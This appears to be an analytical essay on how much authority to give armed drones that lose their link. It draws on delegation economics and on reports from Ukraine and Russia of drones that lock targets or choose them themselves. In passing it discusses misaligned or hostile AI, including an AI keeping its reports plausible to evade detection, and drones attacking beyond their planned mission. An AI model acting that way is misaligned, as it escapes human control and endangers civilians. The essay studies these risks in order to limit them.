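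The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon's directive already uses that phrase, but the Pentagon can change its directive without Congress, which it could not do with a law. The wording leaves open whether a commander who approves a class of target an hour before the attack has exercised enough judgement.

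### Authority that shrinks as it passes down

Blycha and colleagues propose a way to keep advance authority from growing as one machine passes it to another. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register every AI system to an identified person or organisation accountable for it. In a defence force, a digital mandate would name the accountable officer and the authority they have delegated. Each machine that delegates a task would issue a credential limiting what the recipient may do, and that limit could never exceed the delegating machine's own.

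Suppose a commander may authorise attacks on launchers and radar vehicles in all three search areas for an hour. He gives the central controller authority over launchers only, for 30 minutes. The controller can then give one drone authority over launchers in the quarry for ten minutes, but it cannot add radar vehicles or extend the time beyond its own 30 minutes. If the controller is later destroyed, the record still connects the drone's actions to the commander.

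In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone flies in mountains where its planners expect the link to drop. Before launch, it receives several rules on a dedicated chip, which checks each manoeuvre and blocks any that breaks them, with or without a link. Losing contact does not change the authority the drone had at launch, which lasts until it reaches a limit on time, area or target type in its mission plan. When contact returns, the drone sends back a record of what the chip allowed and blocked.

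AULA can also require several officers to approve an attack separately, each through a different system, so that one compromised component can't authorise force. If the link is down, those approvals can't arrive and the attack stays blocked. Like Kennedy's coded locks, the scheme is therefore vulnerable to an enemy who can stop the officers from communicating.

A limit on a group's total strikes is harder to enforce than a limit on each machine. If the commander wants no more than two strikes, but each of the four drones may make one, they could make four without any drone exceeding its own limit. AULA provides for group limits, but machines that can't exchange messages can't keep a shared count. Before launch, the controller would have to allow two drones one strike each and the other two none, even though the launchers might appear in front of the two that aren't allowed to strike.

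The scheme's most important gap is its dependence on the drone's recognition software, the same weakness the Patriot exposed. The chip can check position and time, as ordinary code can, but it cannot check for itself whether the target is a launcher. If the software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, every condition will appear to be met and the chip will let the attack proceed. The record would show exactly who had authorised the attack, which would help an inquiry but would not protect the driver. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and acknowledge that the architecture still needs empirical testing.

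### The attempt to forbid it

Many governments and campaigners want a treaty to settle part of this question. The forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that autonomous weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. Those principles are not binding, and they leave open whether an order given before the link fails satisfies them.

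The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the next morning. Halfway through, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate such rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Russia first held up the agenda and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its content and legal status remain open, so any state can still prevent it from becoming a binding protocol.

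Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has preferred national policies and voluntary commitments over a treaty. States such as Austria want binding prohibitions and limits, because national policies can change with a government, as the order to revise Directive 3000.09 illustrates.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said after the conference that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the outcome an empty agreement that would prolong the talks for years. The International Committee of the Red Cross also favours a ban on autonomous weapons that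 target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, time and area, and human supervision with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. A drone that has lost its link could stay within the limits on targets, time and area, but nobody could supervise it or switch it off.

The longer a machine searches, and the wider the area and the class of targets, the less the commander's permission amounts to a decision about any particular attack. This weakens the usual objection that armies have always used weapons nobody can recall. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, and the person who fires it is plainly responsible for where it lands. The comparison holds for a missile already diving at a launcher that an operator chose, but it is weaker for a drone that searches for half an hour. The gunner knows roughly what is at the aim point when he fires, whereas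 the commander who releases the drone doesn't yet know which vehicle it will find or who will be standing next to it.

Opponents of a ban can point to cases where that loss is small. When an uncrewed boat far out at sea spends a few minutes shooting at missiles coming straight towards it, there is little for a person to judge. A blanket rule against firing without a link would sacrifice the boat to protect almost nobody. But near the villagers' track, the main safeguard is a person's judgement about who is beside the launcher. The commander could not have made that judgement before take-off because the villagers had not yet left their homes.

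## Calculating how much discretion to delegate

Most decisions a cut-off drone faces are less serious than whether to fire. The order for the four drones lets a drone follow a launcher out of its area for up to 1 km, and somebody had to choose that limit without knowing what the drone would find. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in companies. In their models, a principal, such as a head office, has the right to decide, while an agent, such as a local manager, has the facts but wants something slightly different. When the link is dead, the controller is like the head office and the field unit is like the local manager.

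### Limiting an agent's choices

In work from 1977 and 1984, the economist Bengt Holmström asked which options a principal should leave open to an agent who can't be paid for choosing well. Anesi and Seidmann (2011) restate his model in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. An unknown quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the principal's best decision equals that quantity. The agent can see it but prefers a decision higher by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal, so doubling that distance quadruples the loss.

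Suppose the right distance to follow a launcher lies between 0 and 1 km, depending on smoke, traffic and other things only the drone can see. Its software tends to go 200 metres too far, so b is 0.2. If the drone decides, its loss is always b², or 0.04. If the controller has to fix the distance before take-off, its best choice is the middle, 500 metres. Its average loss is then the variance of the unknown distance, written σ², which is the average squared gap between the distance and its mean:

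σ² = ∫₀¹ (θ − ½)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The drone's loss is smaller, so the controller should let it decide. In general, delegation beats a fixed instruction when the squared bias is less than the variance of what the controller doesn't know (b² < σ²). In this example, that means a bias below √(1/12), about 0.29, or 290 metres.

The controller can do better by letting the drone choose freely up to a cap. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, call this threshold delegation and compare it to the way firms let managers approve investments up to a certain size. The best cap in this example is 1 − b, or 800 metres. The drone reaches it whenever the right distance is between 600 metres and 1 km, a range that averages 800 metres. The expected loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³.

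| Drone's bias | Loss with free choice | Loss with the best cap | Loss with a fixed 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap at 800 m) | 0.083 |
| 300 m | 0.090 | 0.054 (cap at 700 m) | 0.083 |
| 400 m | 0.160 | 0.075 (cap at 600 m) | 0.083 |
| 500 m | 0.250 | 0.083 (cap at 500 m) | 0.083 |

A drone with a bias of 300 or 400 metres is too unreliable to choose freely but should still have some discretion. With a bias of 500 metres, the cap allows it no discretion.

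A short menu of options can work better still if the situation takes only a few forms, the case Anesi and Seidmann study. If the right distance can only be 0, 500 metres or 1 km, a drone that wants to go 200 metres too far will still pick correctly when limited to those three options. The distance it wants is always closer to the right option than to either of the others.

With two decisions, a limit on the total can help where separate limits fail. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives an example in which the agent is biased toward choosing too much of both things by the same amount. Once that bias reaches 0.5, separate caps leave the agent no discretion, but a cap on the sum still leaves some. A drone that spends too long over every field could still divide a fixed ten minutes sensibly between two of them, because an equal bias toward both does not affect how it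 compares their needs. In the uniform example, the cap on the sum halves the expected loss compared with fixing both decisions, however large the bias.

### Who decides in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who lacks the facts usually approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority even though the boss keeps formal authority. Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate. An operator who has one minute to approve fifty requests has little real authority over any of them.

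Their model shows what the right to overrule is worth. Let E be the probability that the principal learns the facts, and e the probability that the agent does. B is the value of the principal's favourite project, and α is the share of B that the principal gets, on average, from the agent's favourite. Ignoring the effort each side spends on finding out, keeping formal authority is worth this much more than giving it away:

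E × e × (1 − α) × B

Overruling changes the result only when both sides have the facts and would choose different actions. If e is 0.8 and α is 0.75, a controller that learns the facts 90 percent of the time (E = 0.9) gains 18 percent of B by keeping the power to overrule. If overload cuts E to 0.1, the gain falls to 2 percent of B. When the link is dead, E is zero, and formal authority has value only if the controller used it before take-off to set limits.

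Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the agent can start without approval and the principal can stop it later at some loss. Human supervision of a drone is often similar, with the supervisor stepping in only when a mistake looks worse than the disruption of correcting it. When the link breaks, the supervisor can't step in, so contingent delegation becomes full delegation without anyone choosing it.

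One of the main arguments for delegation doesn't carry over to machines. An employee who knows the boss won't overrule a decision has more reason to investigate it properly. Discretion doesn't make a drone search harder, so the case for granting it has to rest on what the drone can already see.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2000) compares delegating to an agent with asking the agent for information and then deciding, when a biased agent may distort its answer. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) summarises Dessein's finding that delegation does better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In the launcher example, an agent that wants to go 200 metres too far can credibly report only whether the right distance is above or below 100 metres, since it would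 exaggerate anything more precise. The controller would respond with 550 or 50 metres, for an average loss of 0.061, compared with 0.04 if it let the agent choose.

Dessein's result implies that a working link is less valuable than it appears if the unit distorts its reports to influence the controller's decision. Most drone software probably doesn't do this, because it sends its video and position regardless of how the controller will use them, and the controller can judge for itself. The result could matter more for a unit with a capable language model that decides what to include in a report.

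### Obey, use discretion or halt

The simple rule compares two options at a single moment, but during a long outage both get worse, and the unit has a third option, stopping. The model below uses illustrative numbers that do not describe any real drone. In it, t is the number of minutes since the link failed, and a lower score is better.

| Option | Cost at minute t | What the terms mean | What could measure them |
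|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the last order | 1 + 0.5t | 1 is the error in even a fresh order; 0.5 is the rate at which it goes stale | Replays of past missions, in which planners freeze an order and score it against later events |
| Use discretion | (2 + 0.05t)² + 1 | 2 is the unit's bias when the link fails; 0.05 is its drift per minute; 1 is random error, such as a blurred image | Flights on which the drone records its choice and a well-informed supervisor decides separately; long test runs without correction |
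| Halt | 20 | The value of the lost mission and the risk to a stationary machine | Records of past losses, and the commander's own valuation of the mission |

This is the earlier comparison with time added. If a situation changes in small, independent steps, the variance of what the controller doesn't know grows in proportion to time. The term 0.5t therefore corresponds to σ², and (2 + 0.05t)² corresponds to b². Bias might come from training on slightly wrong examples, and drift from a long series of uncorrected decisions.

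At first, following the last order is best. Two minutes after the link fails, when one of the four drones detects the launcher on the track, obeying carries a loss of 2 and discretion a loss of about 5.4. The order goes stale faster than the drone drifts, and the two losses are equal after about 15 minutes. Discretion is then best until about minute 47, when its loss reaches 20 and the unit should halt.

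If the initial bias is 3 instead of 2, discretion is never best. The unit should obey until minute 38, when the loss from following the stale order equals the loss from halting, and then halt. The two cases differ only in the unit's alignment, since the jamming and the rate at which the order goes stale are the same.

| Initial bias | Obey the last order | Use discretion | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
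| 1 | Until minute 3 | Minutes 3 to 67 | After minute 67 |
| 2 | Until minute 15 | Minutes 15 to 47 | After minute 47 |
| 2.4 | Until minute 32 | Minutes 32 to 39 | After minute 39 |
| 3 | Until minute 38 | Never | After minute 38 |

As the bias grows, the period for discretion shrinks quickly, disappearing at about 2.46. Engineers who estimate the bias at 2, give or take 25%, can't tell whether the drone should have half an hour of discretion or none.

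The pace of events matters just as much. If the order goes stale at 0.2 a minute instead of 0.5, as it might when drones are mapping an empty quarry, a unit with a bias of 2 should obey for 95 minutes and then halt. If the unit doesn't drift, the loss from discretion stays at 5, and discretion becomes the best choice after eight minutes and remains so for the rest of the outage.

The hardest part of using such a model would be putting everything on one scale. Flight records can show how often an old order sends a drone to the wrong field, but a commander has to decide how many wasted flights equal one escaped launcher. Treating the penalty for halting as fixed is also a simplification, because a circling drone eventually runs out of power.

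### Errors that cost more in one direction

Squared loss gives the same penalty for going 200 metres too far as for stopping 200 metres short. Over the village track, going too far could take a drone into friendly artillery fire or towards people's homes, while stopping short loses only some information.

Suppose the loss from going too far is four times the loss from stopping short by the same distance. The best fixed instruction then falls from 500 metres to 333, with an average loss of 0.148. A drone that goes too far by b loses 4b², so the controller should let it choose only if its bias is below about 190 metres. If the drone's bias is towards stopping short, it loses only b², and the controller can accept twice as much bias, up to about 380 metres.

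### A bias nobody knows

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. The assumption also suits machines poorly because engineers can correct a known bias without the resistance they would meet from a human manager. If they knew that a drone always went 200 metres too far, they would subtract 200 metres before take-off. The bias that still matters in the field is therefore mostly the part engineers have failed to find or can't predict.

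Unpredictable errors can do harm even when they average out to zero. In the model in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a system's bias varies from problem to problem, and the user's loss depends on the average squared bias. A drone that goes 300 metres too far half the time and stops 300 metres short the other half has an average bias of zero, so a test that reported only the average error would rate it as perfectly aligned. But its average squared bias is 0.09 (with distances in kilometres), so with ordinary symmetric losses, a fixed distance of 500 metres would be slightly better.

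A bias can also appear only in some situations. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory experiment in which a worker and a manager wanted the same project in three situations and opposite ones in a fourth. Only the worker could see which situation had arisen. With the payoffs they chose, the manager should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70 percent, exclude the project the worker prefers in the conflict situation if it is between about 52 and 70 percent, and allow only one project below that. Participants who delegated set tighter limits as conflict became more likely, but many others preferred to keep the decision and ask for advice.

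Such a worker is a better model of a trained drone than Holmström's agent, whose bias is constant. The drone may behave correctly over farmland, forest and roads but wrongly over a refugee camp if its training images included none. Managers in the experiment knew how likely the fourth situation was, but engineers who have never tested a drone over a camp may not know that there is a fourth situation.

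*Friend or Foe* (2025) makes the harsher assumption that an AI is trying either to help its designer or to hurt them, and the designer can't tell which. The designer therefore limits what the AI sees and decides, so that even a hostile one can do only bounded damage. The assumption may be too pessimistic for most drone software, but the method can be used when nobody can defend an estimate of the AI's bias. In the model, a hostile AI also has to keep its reports plausible to avoid detection. That restraint is weaker when nobody will see a drone's report until after the drone has acted.

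### An enemy who learns the rule

The calculation so far assumes that chance determines what the drone finds. An enemy who knew that drones obeyed for 15 minutes and then used discretion could jam them for 16 and have decoys ready. If jamming for 47 minutes made them halt, the enemy could jam them for that long instead. The average loss from past outages would then be a poor guide to the loss from the next one.

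In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look for rules that limit the worst case when the principal has no idea how likely each situation is. A principal who must use one fixed rule should give the agent full freedom up to a bias of 0.5 and none above that. This threshold is higher than the 0.29 found earlier because a fixed instruction also has a bad worst case. A drone told to go 500 metres may be 500 metres wrong, for a loss of 0.25.

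The controller does better by choosing the rule at random. Suppose the bias is 0.5, and the controller fixes the distance at 250 metres a third of the time and otherwise lets the drone choose any distance from 500 metres to 1 km. The average loss in the worst situation then falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The best rule He and colleagues find has a default of about 408 metres, allows nothing between that and at least 592 metres, and then offers a range whose limits vary at random. This reduces the average loss in the worst situation to about 0.17.

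The most useful part for a machine is the gap between the default and the next permitted distance. A drone biased toward going slightly too far would always exceed the default by a little if it were allowed to. If the next permitted distance is much longer, the drone leaves the default only when conditions clearly call for it. An order could create this gap by allowing a drone either to stay near its area or to commit to a full pursuit, with nothing in between.

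He and colleagues prove that their rule remains the best even if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. An enemy can undermine that limit too, because decoys built to fool a particular camera may push its errors beyond anything seen in testing. Their worst case also covers only the facts an agent finds, not an opponent who chooses when to cut the link. Randomising the rules would make the drones harder to predict, but would be hard to explain to the family of someone killed because a drone happened to draw the permissive one.

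### Mistakes nobody can undo

Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that a principal might keep formal authority because the agent could otherwise impose very bad decisions in some circumstances. For an armed drone this is the central problem. The simple models use a squared loss, in which a slightly larger error causes only a slightly larger loss, but an armed drone that misreads one image can kill a family.

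The three-option model can include such an event. Let p be the probability that using discretion leads to a catastrophe, and L the cost of the catastrophe. The cost of discretion then rises by p × L. Suppose L is 10,000, or 500 times the cost of halting, and the initial bias is 2 again. If p is 1 in 10,000, the cost of discretion rises by 1, and discretion is best from minute 20 to minute 45 instead of from minute 15 to minute 47. If p is 1 in 1,000, the cost rises by 10 and discretion is never best, so the drone should obey until minute 38 and then halt, as it should with a bias of 3.

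The highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe is about 1 in 2,600. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a drone is safer than that would take roughly 7,900 independent trials without a catastrophe, because a drone exactly at the limit would have a 5 percent chance of passing that many by luck. The trials would also have to resemble real missions, including whatever the enemy does to confuse the camera. Doubling L halves the acceptable probability and doubles the number of trials needed. Testing can't determine L, because it depends on how bad people judge the harm to be.

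Obeying an old order can also be catastrophic, for example if the order was to strike a building that has since filled with refugees. So the comparison should count only the risk that discretion adds. If the old order keeps the weapons locked, almost all the risk of a wrongful strike comes from discretion.

The same arithmetic shows how much benefit would justify letting a cut-off drone fire. Suppose that permission to fire destroys one more launcher every four missions but kills villagers once every hundred. The permission is worthwhile only if a commander considers those deaths less than 25 times as bad as a launcher escaping (0.25 / 0.01). Four drones with the same software might also make the same mistake together, which would make the bad outcome worse without making it more frequent.

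When a harm is irreversible, waiting can be better than acting even if the harm is not enormous, because the link may come back. Suppose a drone is 97 percent sure that the people beside a launcher are its crew. Destroying the launcher scores 1, and killing villagers scores −20. Firing immediately scores 0.97 − (0.03 × 20) = 0.37 on average, so a calculation that considered only firing or leaving would favour firing. But if the drone can keep the launcher in view, and there is a 60 percent chance that contact returns in time for a person to decide correctly, waiting scores 0.6 × 0.97, or about 0.58. The drone loses four launchers in ten by waiting, but it does better on average because firing immediately would remove the chance to find out who the people were.

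Removing only the irreversible option gives up less than removing all discretion. In the experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, the manager earns 10 points when the worker chooses the worst project in the conflict situation. If that became a loss of 1,000, the manager would need to be about 97 percent sure of agreement, instead of 70 percent, before allowing all three projects. Allowing only the other two would be no riskier than before. A weapons lock on the drones similarly leaves them free to decide how far to follow a launcher and when to turn back. The small remaining risk is mostly that a drone carrying explosives will crash where people live.

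## What drones decide for themselves today

Most drones in Ukraine decide much less than the four in the launcher example, which search, follow and turn back without help. According to CSIS, a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, typically takes three to six people. They include the pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software has taken over some of these tasks much faster than others.

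| Function | What the drone works out for itself | Use in Ukraine and Russia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Where it is, and how to reach a given place without satellite signals | Routine as an aid |
| Target recognition | Which objects in the camera's view look like tanks, lorries or people | Routine as an aid to the operator |
| Final approach | How to steer into a target that a person has picked | Routine, and standard on some cheap models |
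| Target selection | Which object to attack | Rare; Russia's V2U is the main case |
| Replanning | What to do instead when the plan no longer works | Rare, and limited to narrow tasks |

### Navigation and recognition

Some Ukrainian drones can follow a set route under jamming by matching camera images of the ground against satellite maps, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider report. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this method works poorly when visibility is low or the surroundings change quickly. The best systems combine several kinds of sensor, but a small expendable drone can't spare the weight and power that each one requires.

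Recognition software labels objects in the drone's picture for the operator. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, found that the software's range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second recognises a vehicle from 1 km away, its operator has 50 seconds to check it, compared with 15 seconds from 300 metres. The longer range also lets the operator confirm the target while the drone is still high enough to have a good link.

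Ukrainian firms mostly train small models on small sets of images, which lets them run the software on cheap chips and retrain it quickly, as they must whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. The best object-detection models that fit on such hardware perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They recognize familiar types of equipment reasonably well but have more trouble distinguishing a working tank from a wreck, or a soldier from a civilian. Those distinctions matter most when no operator can check the picture.

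It is unclear whether decoys fool the software more often than they fool people. The 2025 CSIS study says AI can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) suggests that dummy targets might work as a defence against AI guidance. Both could be right at different times, since each side adapts to the other.

### The final approach

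An operator marks the target on the screen when they want the drone to finish an attack by itself. The onboard software then finds the same object in each new camera frame and corrects the drone's course until impact. The software needs no further input from the operator, so the attack can continue after the link fails.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, said in August 2026 that a large share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock. One of them, the Hornet, stays in touch with its operator through Starlink, but a steep dive can break the link when a correction would be most urgent. Target lock then completes the strike, 24 Канал reports.

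Russia has made target tracking standard on a very cheap drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study based on open sources and interviews, describes the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that initially cost about $300. Once an operator has locked onto a target, the drone's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying what it is. If the target were a lorry and it passed behind a bus, such software might continue towards the bus.

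Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated Russian drone that costs around $50,000. A feature that was cheap to add has therefore spread much further than more ambitious kinds of autonomy.

The best available hit rates come from the CSIS study of March 2025. Autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. The study counts the final approach as part of autonomous navigation, so the figures do not isolate the effect of automating that stage. Units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This roughly matches the hit rates, since a 15 percent success rate means an average of about seven drones per hit and a 75 percent rate means 1.3.

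The gain is probably real, because the difference is so large, but the exact percentages deserve some caution. CSIS based the study on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, rather than on a controlled trial. A drone could count as successful if it struck within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Only part of the improvement comes from surviving a lost link, because the software also makes up for unskilled pilots, who can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in total. Jamming has changed since then, so the percentages may no longer apply.

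Most of that gain doesn't require a drone to choose what to attack, but people must accept a short period in which they may be unable to stop it. Locking on from farther away helps against jamming but leaves more time for a bus, for example, to arrive beside the target. A drone diving at 30 metres a second takes 10 seconds to cover 300 metres but more than a minute to cover 2 km.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a person or a machine steered a particular attack. ZALA, the Lancet's manufacturer, credited its drones with hitting a fast Ukrainian boat, which suggested that onboard software had guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator separately described switching on an AI feature called "Ira" for the last part of an attack, so the drone may have the feature but not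 have used it against the boat.

### Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in lorries, moved them close to Russian air bases and attacked the aircraft parked there. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and carried on with the help of AI. According to 24 Канал, these drones continued along a programmed route and automatically struck designated targets.

In Spiderweb, people decided beforehand what the drones would attack, though a drone might finish the last part of its flight without a pilot. News coverage at the time made Ukrainian AI drones sound more independent. Summarising a *Financial Times* report, Коваленко (2025) described them in *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни* as striking Russian targets without a pilot.

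The raid was also unusually well suited to continuing an attack without a link. A parked bomber has a distinctive shape, stays where it is and stands on an airfield closed to the public. An order to attack it will probably still be right a few minutes later, which may not be true for a launcher on a village track. Ukraine's account doesn't include how many drones lost contact or how many of those hit anything, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate for AI guidance.

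### Drones that choose their own targets

Russia's V2U is the most advanced example in combat. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg over 40 to 60 km, and a petrol version can travel more than 100 km. A laser altimeter helps it fly low, and an onboard Nvidia computer runs an image-recognition network to find vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

The strongest evidence of the V2U's independence is that the drones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of external communication. Those intercepted in June and July contained mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used to contact them. The later drones have no link to jam, but no operator can correct or stop them either. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

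In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us still had modems at that point, before the June and July interceptions, so an operator might have played some part. The later drones clearly flew without an operator, but the most detailed report of target selection is about the earlier ones.

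Even if the software did choose the target, the report doesn't establish whether it worked as its designers intended. They may have programmed it to favor large groups of vehicles, or it may have responded to something they hadn't anticipated.

CSIS says in a mid-2026 study that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. It also says in the study that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if they use different standards. CSIS describes end-to-end autonomy as giving a machine a goal and letting it plan the route, find the target and decide how to strike. The V2U appears to do a narrower version of this, following a planned mission and recognising a limited set of things. If it selects and attacks targets by itself, it is still an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

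Goncharuk (2025) argues in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that Russia and China are already building machines that need no satellite navigation, data links "or even instructions". The V2U drone supports the claim about navigation and links, but not the one about instructions, since someone planned its mission and trained the network that recognises its targets.

Ukraine officially keeps people in charge of decisions to attack. But Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has described a test near Bakhmut in about the summer of 2024. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The journal calls the test a one-off. A later article, Small Wars Journal (2026), adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. It also says that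 flying drones without a constant link has become fairly common in Ukraine, but giving them full authority to select and kill has not.

Software needs very little judgement to carry out an instruction to destroy everything, but the people who send the drones must be right that only enemies are in the area. Near the villagers' track, that could stop being true within minutes.

### The Swedish test

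A more careful demonstration took place at a snow-covered Swedish test range in January 2026, but the press did not report it until September. A small drone from the defence company BAE Systems found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that people defined the mission and launched the drone, and that a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

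The drone's freedom was limited to what people had prepared. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that it relied on a map drawn by a person. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the AI, and its *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* explains that the software ranks targets by the needs of the mission. This ranking resembles the ranked list of equipment in Corbett's proposal for a drone that searches and reports, but this drone also attacked.

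The test shows that a small computer can handle detection, ranking and attack. Downing (2026) notes in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* that none of this required a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models available). The test is much weaker evidence of reliability. Even if every trial were independent and identical, one success in one trial would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. The test also took place on a prepared range, without villagers or an enemy trying to deceive the camera.

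The drone didn't need the link to choose its target, but the link stayed up throughout the exercise, so the pilot could have stepped in. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike.

A British test in Wales gave the machines less authority. Eight drones searched for and tracked targets, and a person then approved the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). When the link works, the operator is spared most of the searching. If it fails before approval arrives, the drones need either a fixed default action or advance authority to strike.

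Choosing targets is less risky when the targets are other drones. Ukraine's defence ministry has reported technology that automates up to 95 percent of an interception, leaving an operator to pick the incoming drone. The Swedish K100XR interceptor goes further because its data link is optional, according to Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor*. An interceptor could still bring down a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft by mistake, as the Patriot battery did, but it usually has fewer bystanders to tell apart from its target.

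Some weapons have selected targets for decades by detecting radar transmissions. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch. A transmitting radar is far easier to identify than a launcher under netting.

### Changing the plan

Drones replan mainly where people have narrowly defined their choices. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets one drone scout a route while two others carry explosives. A person marks the area and authorises the attack, and the drones decide which of them strikes and when. If one fails, another takes over its task, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The software reassigns tasks but does not assess whether they still make sense.

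Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised a more ambitious system, a large combat drone that would direct up to ten smaller ones and give them new tasks in flight. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had fielded it, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm its use. Exhibition models and company videos are therefore weak evidence of what drones can do.

When jamming cuts off a field unit, the hardest replanning questions are about purpose. A drone may have to decide whether a new target matters more than the one in its order, or whether the people it sees mean it should abandon the attack. No system described here has shown that it can make those decisions reliably in combat. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) similarly reported in September that AI helped with navigation, recognition and route correction but could not yet fully replace an operator.

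### Keeping the link

Armies can also respond to jamming by protecting the connection. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video between the drone and its pilot. The enemy has no radio control signal to jam. The cable can also maintain the connection when the drone flies behind a hill that would block a radio signal.

Fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This is strong evidence that troops still want a person in control and will accept considerable inconvenience to keep one. However, one organisation's choices don't represent both armies, and supply or price may explain some of the change.

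Cable adds weight. If the cable and its spool weighed 100 grams per kilometre, 15 km would add 1.5 kg, half the weight of the V2U's largest warhead. Bondar notes that cable reduces payload and endurance, while the Molniya's target lock reduces neither. A cable can also snag or break, so the drone still needs a default action. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so cable doesn't help a controller with too many machines to direct.

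A target lock protects the attack from jamming, but a cable also lets the pilot change course or call off the attack until the moment of impact. That control is worth some lost range where civilians might appear.

A relay keeps a radio link working by shortening the distance each transmission travels. In the earlier example, with the operator 10 km from the drone and the jammer 1 km beyond it, the jamming was 100 times as strong as the operator's signal. A relay 2 km behind the drone, with the same power and antennas, would cut that ratio to (2/1)², or 4. At the relay, which is 8 km from the operator and 3 km from the jammer, the ratio would be (8/3)², or about 7. Both are below the 17 that the example receiver can tolerate, so the commands would get through.

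An airborne relay gives the army another aircraft to fly and protect, and losing it cuts off every drone it supports. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, already attacks antennas and satellite terminals because they support Ukraine's drone operations. Satellite equipment is also expensive for a disposable drone. Better optics and a satellite connection together raise the Molniya's price from about $300 to about $5,000.

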